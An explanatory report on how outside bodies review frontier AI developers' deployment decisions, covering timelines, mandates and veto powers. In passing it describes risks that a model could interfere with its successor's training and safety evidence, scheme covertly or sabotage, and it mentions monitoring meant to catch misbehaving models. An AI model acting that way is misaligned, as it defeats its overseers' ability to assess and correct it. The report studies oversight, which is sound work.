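# External Review of AI Developers' Deployment Decisions

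## What a deployment decision is and who outside the company can review it

A deployment decision is a developer's decision to put an AI model into use, widen its use, or keep it in use. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make these decisions for the most capable systems, usually called frontier models. Their decisions matter to outsiders because a model that explains biology or writes software may also help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and because a model with wide access to a company's own systems may do damage nobody asked for. In an external review, a body that the developer does not own or govern examines such a decision and the evidence for it. The reviewer may be a nonprofit, a firm or a government institute.

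### From training checkpoint to general release

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals along the way. Staff test the checkpoints and either pick one as good enough to work with or send the model back for more training. Outside testers are sometimes involved this early. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. But the developer may train a checkpoint further or add new safeguards between the test and the launch, and the testers' findings then describe a version that the public never gets.

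Next comes internal deployment, in which the company's own employees use the model, often before any public release. This can go on for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased Anthropic systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as when working unaided. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is poor evidence of how much faster they worked, but it leaves little doubt that staff were relying on a model that customers could not buy.

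Internal use carries its own danger because a model that helps build its successor could interfere with the successor's training and with the evidence the company uses to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names this risk and commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic makes that determination itself, and the 30 days start only then, so the public may learn of an internal deployment well after it began. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require a risk assessment before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

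After internal use, the developer may open the model to selected customers or testers. It must then decide who gets access and which safeguards apply to them. Anthropic, for example, lets some trusted users use its models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The developer may also stop at this point. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, cites that statement alongside a later hold on the general release of some newer models until the misuse filters improve. A decision to wait rests on the same evidence as a decision to go ahead, and a reviewer can examine it in the same way.

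General release makes the model available to anyone who signs up or pays. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. After launching a hosted model, the developer still has to decide whether to connect it to new tools, loosen a safeguard, or withdraw it when something goes wrong.

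### Who decides, and on what papers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, company experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The draft and criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that Anthropic created to guard its public mission. However, if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both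 approve the report.

Few developers are this explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found that most did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero; Anthropic, the only company to document such a post in detail, scored 75%. The scores measure what companies had written down, and their practice may be better or worse.

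Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers do not. Crossing a threshold therefore changes what Anthropic has to argue and publish but does not automatically stop a release, except in certain scenarios that depend on what rivals are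 doing. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so a reviewer must first establish which one governed the decision.

Developers report on the models themselves in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and usually includes evaluation results, although NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that details of how the company reached them can be scant. In a risk report, a developer assesses the risks its models pose and its safeguards against them. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, rather than with each release, covering all its public models and the internal models it judges to raise the risk significantly.

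Some risk reports contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its chapter on misalignment on eight claims. Misalignment here means that models pursue goals their makers did not intend. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Because the claims are listed separately, a reviewer who rejects one can work out how much of the conclusion the others still support.

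### Why a test result does not settle a release

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, typically by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Suppose a model answers most of a set of hard questions about handling viruses. The company cannot decide whether to release it from the score alone. The decision also depends on who will have access, how well the filters hold up under attack, what else a would-be attacker lacks besides knowledge, and how much risk the company may fairly impose on other people. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure. The developer first assesses the model's capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer then applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic also judges whether the benefits justify the risks,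 which no benchmark measures.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that evaluation results are very hard to generalize beyond the setting tested. He still thought they were fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. A reviewer can reasonably use a test this way, as evidence for one claim in an argument.

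An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could complete every step, pass such an audit, and still release a model based on a bad argument.

Reviewing the decision means asking whether the evidence supports it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, did something close to this for one part of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could therefore accept the conclusion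 while disputing a step in the reasoning, which a pass mark on a test could not have shown.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement such a step can involve. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) at the doubled rate.

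METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. That leaves open whether the rate had doubled, and Anthropic's definition of its threshold also requires a judgement about causes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated 9 November and contained the opposite finding, but only for that model. Both statements can be true, but a reviewer who had tested only Mythos 5.2 would have missed the claim in the filing, which had the larger consequences.

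### What developers ask outsiders to do

OpenAI sorts its outside testing into three forms. In independent evaluations, other organisations apply their own methods. For GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and some testers received versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's written reasoning. In a methodology review, outsiders examine tests that the company ran itself. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model with published weights, because the tests involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that. The reviewers spent several weeks on it, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field. Biologists, for instance, scored how much the model would help a novice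 compared with someone like themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum instead groups outside assessments by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's work, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation includes what the Forum calls a holistic review, in which the assessor traces the reasoning from test results to the deployment decision and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This is the closest form on either list to external review as defined above. Neither OpenAI nor the Forum gives the outsider a vote on the release. OpenAI treats the findings as additional evidence and makes the decision itself.

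The bodies that do this work, or could, differ mainly in where their access and authority come from.

- Nonprofit evaluators test models and examine developers' arguments, usually by agreement with the company. METR is one; SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, is another.
- Commercial firms do such work for a fee, alongside other business. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluators, reviewers who work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, confirms that embedded evaluators have since begun work.
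- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, bring public staff and can draw on knowledge that the state keeps secret. OpenAI works with both.
- Regulators take their authority from statute. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.
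- International bodies and summits have mostly set shared expectations rather than examined particular models. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored followed the AI Seoul Summit of 2024.

### Three advantages of the developer

Whichever body does the reviewing, the developer controls operations, holds the evidence and sets the timetable.

Because the company controls operations, the reviewer sees the model only through the access the company provides. The company decides whether testers get a version without safeguards, and it can change the safeguards, instructions or connected tools the day after they finish. Outsiders cannot run some experiments at all, as with gpt-oss. The reviewer also cannot observe whether the company did what it announced. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objected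 that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. The objection is partly fair, although Tech Trenches concedes that a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, had already mentioned a delay.

The developer also holds the evidence, including test logs, internal usage data, results for unreleased models and the doubts of its own staff. METR got more access than most reviewers when it studied Anthropic's research, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Anthropic then removed material before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive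 and would show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to take part of the argument on trust.

The company knows when it wants to launch and tells the reviewer when to start. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but received four, according to its own account, cited by NPR. Anthropic's policy allows more time, but the review starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. When the company seeks a full external review of a risk report, it sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic writes that it will try to schedule the external review before the review by the board and the trust, and may later require this.

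## How far release speed outruns review time

A reviewer who wants to finish with one large Anthropic model before the next arrives has about five weeks. In 2026 the company released larger models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the next pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, 48 days later. The four intervals average 38 days, but the longest is more than twice the shortest, so a reviewer cannot safely plan around the average.

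Google releases models in bursts. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, after Gemini 4 Argon in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. METR works with both companies and with the developer of Fable and Mythos. To review everything the three companies released between 9 and 18 November, it would have had to examine seven models, although Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

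### How long reviews take

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risks from AI agents working inside four companies. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed and 92 days after it opened. The companies received the findings sooner because METR first wrote each of them a private report. They then had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

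METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took about as long. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and the report came out on 5 November, 85 days after the work began. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, plans a longer stay at OpenAI, with a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

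Testers who get a model shortly before its release have far less time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with the time evaluators actually had. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, a fifth of the Code's figure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the evaluators METR and Frontier Design as pre-release testers of that model but does not give the length of their access.

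Complaints about short testing go back to at least April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed with thoroughness. Both accounts can be true, because automation makes existing tests faster to run but helps much less when a tester sees something odd and wants to design a new test.

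### Dividing one by the other

If a reviewer starts a new review with every release, the number of reviews in progress at any time is the length of a review divided by the interval between releases. For a 120-day review and a release every 35 days, that is 120 ÷ 35, or 3.4. This is also roughly how many newer models will be out by the time the report on the first one is ready. The table applies Anthropic's 35-day average to every review, including Apollo's at OpenAI, to put them on one scale.

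| Review or access period | Length in days | Newer models released before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One week with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 0.2 |
| The EU Code's 20 business days | 28 | 0.8 |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, start to publication | 85 | 2.4 |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, start of window to publication | 92 | 2.6 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | about 120 | 3.4 |

The estimate for METR's work at Anthropic is close to what happened. Anthropic released two larger models while METR was working, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the report. But the estimate depends heavily on the time between releases. During a 120-day review, a developer would release 5.7 newer models if it released one every 21 days, and 2.5 if it released one every 48 days.

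A reviewer can keep up with such a schedule only by running several teams at once, which at Apollo's team size means about twenty people for a single developer. One team working through the models in turn would review only three of the about ten larger models Anthropic released in a year.

### What the division leaves out

The calculation overstates the work by treating every release as an equally large and entirely new job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so one study of capabilities can serve for both. Evidence also carries over between models that differ more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) places Opus 5 close to the earlier Fable 5 in general ability and behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. A reviewer who had already measured Mythos 5's hacking ability could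 use that result as a provisional upper limit for Opus 5 and spend a few days checking it. The deployment decision might still need a new review if the new model were available to more people.

Counting smaller models shortens the average interval between releases. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, between two of the larger models (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), and including it brings the average for June to November down to 31 days. Constantin (2026) counts still more models in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*. Whether Sonnet 5 should be counted depends on the risk under review. Anthropic found it much weaker at cybersecurity tasks than its Opus models, so a reviewer worried about hacking could reasonably leave it for later. But Anthropic also built it to run autonomously at a level that had recently required larger models, so someone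 studying unsupervised agents would want to review it.

The most serious omission is models that are not sold outside the company, such as Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4, which can change the findings. METR's figure for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.9 with recent internal models included, while one of the company's system cards had put it at about 1.7 without them, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reviewer who starts work at each public launch would learn of this difference only after the company's own researchers had been using the models.

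### Tests wear out

More time would not help much if reviewers had no informative tests to run. A capability test is useful as long as the newest models still fail parts of it, and they are failing fewer and fewer parts.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, for example the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long human testers took to complete the task. To estimate the time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of very long tasks, and a lucky or unlucky result on one of them can change it substantially. By April, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure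 AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A reviewer could not tell from this range whether the model could do less than a day's work unaided or more than a week's.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the tasks METR added would take a person far longer than any in the original suite, and others call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

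These tasks still separate models from people, as a reviewer needs them to, but they take a lot of work to grade. A program can check whether code works, but METR's researchers had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves. The models' poor results also suggest that reviewers cannot yet keep pace with new releases by having models write replacement tests.

How quickly a test suite becomes too easy depends on how quickly models improve. METR's original chart showed that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, a suite whose longest tasks are four times as long as a model can now complete will last about eight months. A model released at the end of Apollo's pilot could handle tasks twice as long as those a model released at the start could handle.

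Short access periods make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks and existing tools, which are the tests most likely to have become too easy for new models. A short review can therefore end with a high score on an old test and no way to find out how much more the model can do.

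A high score does not prove that the danger has arrived, either. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models achieve in real research, because their designers favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of real internal tasks that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, a reviewer should put less weight on the score and more on records of what models do at work. But those records belong to the developer, so the reviewer would depend more on the company. Naam could use little from Anthropic because it had not released data of the same quality.

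### Ways to win back time

Reviewers can start before training ends. OpenAI plans to give Apollo training checkpoints, and to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This gives reviewers more weeks to work without moving the launch date. It also increases the security risk, because more people handle an unfinished model, and takes up the time of staff who must explain it. As with any test on a checkpoint, customers may get a different version from the one reviewed, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen even within 20 business days. The developer therefore has to leave time for a short second review of the final version.

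Continuous review is not tied to launch dates. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to cover a company rather than a model and to recur periodically, regardless of what the company was releasing. This suits risks from internal use, which has no launch date. But it requires permanent staff on both sides and doesn't give a separate verdict on each release. Findings also become outdated between rounds. METR expected the dangers it had assessed in February and March to grow substantially within months, and tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic released five of its larger models between June and November.

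Reviewers could save time by examining only what has changed since the last model. Charnock and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that queries to the model and minimal background information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability would call for much deeper access. This would save a lot of work on Anthropic's schedule, where several releases overlap in ability. The approach fails if the company decides which updates are minor, or if reviewers compare each model only with the one before. Five updates that each increase a dangerous ability by 10% increase it by 61% in total, though none looks alarming on its own. Reviewers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that got a full review. Version numbers don't show which updates are minor. TecAdmin describes Fable 5.2, nominally a small step from 5.1, as ahead of Opus 5.5 on almost every capability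 that Anthropic tested.

Safeguards often last longer than models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the safeguards it had developed for its most capable models, so a thorough attack on those filters would yield evidence about more than one product. OpenAI and METR intend to stress-test the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models, after an earlier exercise of the same kind. The drawback is mainly the need for secrecy, because a tester who learns how to defeat a filter has information that criminals could use. The results also stay valid for only a limited time. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Something in the filtering or in the model's response to it has therefore changed, and a reviewer would have to check that harmful requests still fail. A harmful request that gets through also does more damage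 when the model is more capable.

Advance notice burdens the developer least. If reviewers know four weeks ahead when access to a model will begin and roughly what it can do, they can write tests and book specialists before then. The developer gives up some commercial secrecy and may have to announce a date that later slips. Notice gives reviewers no extra time with the model, though, and someone must still enforce the agreed access if a promised five days becomes four. It is hard to see a good argument against notice, but it would leave most of the gap between release speed and review time in place.

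The remaining option is to slow the releases. For a single team to finish one 120-day review before starting the next, Anthropic would have to cut its larger releases from about ten a year to three. Even the Code's 20 business days would not have fitted between the two September releases, which were 21 days, or at most 15 working days, apart. Slowing releases is the only one of the six measures that gives a reviewer more time with the finished model, and also the only one that makes customers wait.

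### What waiting costs

People who object to delay argue that a useful model does no good while it waits for review, and that a company that waits may lose ground to a less careful one. Amodei accepts much of this. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he expects benefits in medicine and science and because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

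Amodei's estimates support the second argument. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A four-month wait for a review could use up a company's whole lead over an American rival and between a third and two-thirds of its lead over a Chinese one. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

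Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that they now need to go slowly enough to do it safely. He wants the American government and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. If a rule makes every American developer wait, none of them loses its place to another, so delay hurts each of them much less than it would hurt a company that waited alone. The reply is weaker on China, where it depends on an agreement that does not yet exist or on export controls preserving the American lead.

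How much users lose from a delay depends on the model. Opus 5.5 performed at about the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Three more weeks of review would have kept a cheaper product from customers who could already buy a comparable one. Users would lose more from a delay to a model that found new drugs. But a model with a large new ability also most needs a full review, so a sensible policy would reserve long reviews for such models and let cheaper variants through on a light check.

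If a company's researchers keep using a model to build the next one while the public waits, the delay affects only customers and does nothing about the risks of internal use. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is half the Code's minimum. Ninety would have been enough for METR's 85-day assessment at Anthropic. The 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety.

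## Setting the reviewer's mandate: which decisions, what powers, what deadline

A review mandate sets out in writing which decisions the reviewer examines, with what powers, and by what deadline. It also settles in advance who decides questions such as whether a project counts as safety research, whether an update is minor, and whether four days of access is enough when the agreement was for five. Where the mandate leaves a gap, the developer tends to decide, because it has the model and can go ahead while the argument continues.

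### What starts a review

A new model is the easiest trigger for review to check, since the developer announces it. But an existing model can become more dangerous under the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute counts several changes after launch as reasons to test again, including connecting the model to web search or other software, training it further for a particular field, and allowing customers to fine-tune it. It also counts outside events that the developer does not control and may not know about, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards.

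A mandate can use a capability threshold as its trigger, which saves reviewers from spending a month on a cheaper version of a model they have already reviewed. Someone must then judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic makes that judgment. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, the company must complete a full one only if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the threshold for automated AI research, and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers could not tell whether they agreed with it.

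Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold. The statement did not clearly trigger a review, because it relied on expectations about future models and the trigger requires a conclusion about a particular model.

Widening access should also count as a reviewable decision, because moving a model from fifty vetted companies to the general public changes who can misuse it even if the weights are unchanged. Internal deployment is harder for outsiders to police because there is no public launch. Anthropic has its own review process before internal deployment, which it describes in its August risk report. Its policy also requires it to discuss in each report whether internal deployments since the previous one still seem reasonable. An outsider who reads these reports can criticise a decision months later, but to influence the decision, a reviewer would need notice before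 staff started using the model.

Developers also loosen safeguards, often for good reasons, such as when a filter keeps blocking legitimate biology work. Anthropic's policy does not require outside review of such changes, although the company commits to reporting noteworthy ones, generally in its next risk report. A mandate could instead set a numerical threshold that triggers review. Suppose the reviewer tests a filter on a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests, and it blocks 990 before an update and 970 after. The share blocked has fallen by only two percentage points, but the number of harmful requests that get through has tripled, from 10 to 30. A threshold based on the number that get through would catch this change, which a threshold based on the percentage blocked might miss.

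### The question, and what the reviewer may do with the answer

Anthropic asks external reviewers whether a risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims they dispute, and what would reduce the risk. Reviewers also judge the report's redactions. A reviewer could do all of this thoroughly without considering whether the company should release a model.

A narrower question can be easier to answer, and its answer can be easier to reuse. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic argued that the same assessment would hold for future models within a specified scope. If a reviewer accepts such a scope, the developer can release models without a new review until one falls outside it.

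Apollo Research wants third parties to review the training run as well as the finished model, including the rewards, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs during training. It argues that tests on the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Reviewing the training run as well is much more work than testing the finished model alone, and is unlikely to fit into the last month before a launch.

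The most useful question to ask a reviewer about a deployment decision is probably whether the evidence supports releasing this version to these users with these safeguards. This keeps the reviewer focused on risk, where it has some expertise, and leaves the developer to make the case for the benefits.

A reviewer can be given the power to comment privately, comment publicly, delay a release, or forbid it. The company loses nothing by ignoring a private comment. A public comment may damage its reputation, though possibly after the release. A delay gives the company time to fix a problem, or the reviewer time to finish a test, but it eventually expires, whereas a ban has no end date.

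Anthropic's scheme gives outside evaluators only the weaker half of this range of powers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish. Those in the upper two don't, although Anthropic can require certain redactions. As NDTV describes them, none of the tiers lets evaluators delay a deployment.

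The mandate also has to name who can overrule the reviewer. If the chief executive set the launch date and can dismiss an objection in private, the reviewer is only giving advice. Taking the dispute to the board and publishing the reasons would make named people defend the decision, even if the release went ahead, and their explanation would be on record if the model later caused harm.

### Release by default or hold by default

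Reviewers and developers both miss deadlines, so the mandate must set a default for when a review runs late. Either the developer may release the model on the planned date unless the reviewer objects, or the model stays on hold until the reviewer has finished.

If a release goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, the developer gains from sending evidence late. Suppose the reviewer has 20 days and the developer sends the results of its safeguard tests on day 15. The reviewer then has only five days to find a fault in them. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers are busy in the weeks before a launch, test logs take effort to assemble, and the company loses nothing if they are late. The reviewer could object to the release solely because the results were late, but only if the mandate allows it.

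If a developer can't release a model until the reviewer approves it, the developer has a strong reason to send its evidence promptly, because each day of delay may cost it a day of sales. But the reviewer can then block a release just by asking for another test, without having to defend any finding. It will probably also lean towards caution, because people will blame it if it passes a model that helps somebody make a weapon, but few will notice if holding a model back means researchers find a medicine two months late. The developer's rivals also profit from a long review. Even a conscientious reviewer will create a queue if it has one team that can finish only three of the ten models it receives each year.

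Holding a release by default makes more sense for a large jump in capability, or for published weights, which the developer can never recall. Releasing by default is reasonable for a cheaper variant of a fully reviewed model, especially if the developer can withdraw it quickly. For most other decisions, the mandate can make each side bear the consequences of its own delays, which neither default does by itself.

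### Powers that developers have granted so far

Until February 2026, a reviewer who found Anthropic's safeguards inadequate could cite the company's promise, as worded in May 2025, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic itself judged whether its protections were adequate. It dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

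*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. GovAI is right about honesty, but the change also removed the clearest link between a bad finding and a pause. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has that lead.

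Version 3.0 introduced a commitment to work towards external review of risk reports, which Anthropic calls an experiment. Reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information.

But a risk report mainly covers models that are already on sale. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with a cut-off up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after one cut-off might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic then asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. The policy sets no consequence for a missed deadline and does not require the company to respond to the findings. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy requires external review only for risk reports.

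In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the powers to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust's older power to withhold approval of a report matters more, but it covers only reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals. The trust is legally separate from Anthropic, but it elects members of the company's board and relies on the company's briefings, so it is better understood as part of Anthropic's governance than as an external reviewer.

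OpenAI has given a stronger power to an internal body. In September 2024 it announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee major launches with the full board and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

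| Body | Outside the company? | What brings it in | Strongest power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewer under Anthropic's policy | Yes | A heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, or a request from the trust | Public criticism |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Legally separate, but part of the company's governance | A risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Refusing to approve the report |
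| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No | A briefing on a major release | Delay |

Most other companies promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and a reviewer cannot show that a company has broken a promise to consider such a step.

### Should an outside reviewer have a veto?

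A company that has spent heavily on a model and fears a rival's next release is poorly placed to judge whether to delay releasing the model. It can also rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did. An outside reviewer's veto would guard against both problems, provided the company could not cancel it.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument when the rule applies to everyone. In its recommendations for the industry, it favours having third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei recalls arguing in June for government power to block releases.

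Opponents of a veto can point to weaknesses in the evidence from evaluations. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify assumptions that evaluations depend on, including that testers have thought of the relevant threats and drawn out the model's full abilities. They argue that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. A reviewer who blocks a release on such evidence may be wrong, and the mistake would harm the company and its customers.

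However, the developer relies on the same weak evidence when it decides to go ahead. Barnett and Thiergart would make developers state and justify their assumptions, which puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to release the model. Even so, a permanent ban shouldn't be based on an estimate as uncertain as METR's figure for the speed-up at Anthropic. A delay to collect more data is much easier to defend.

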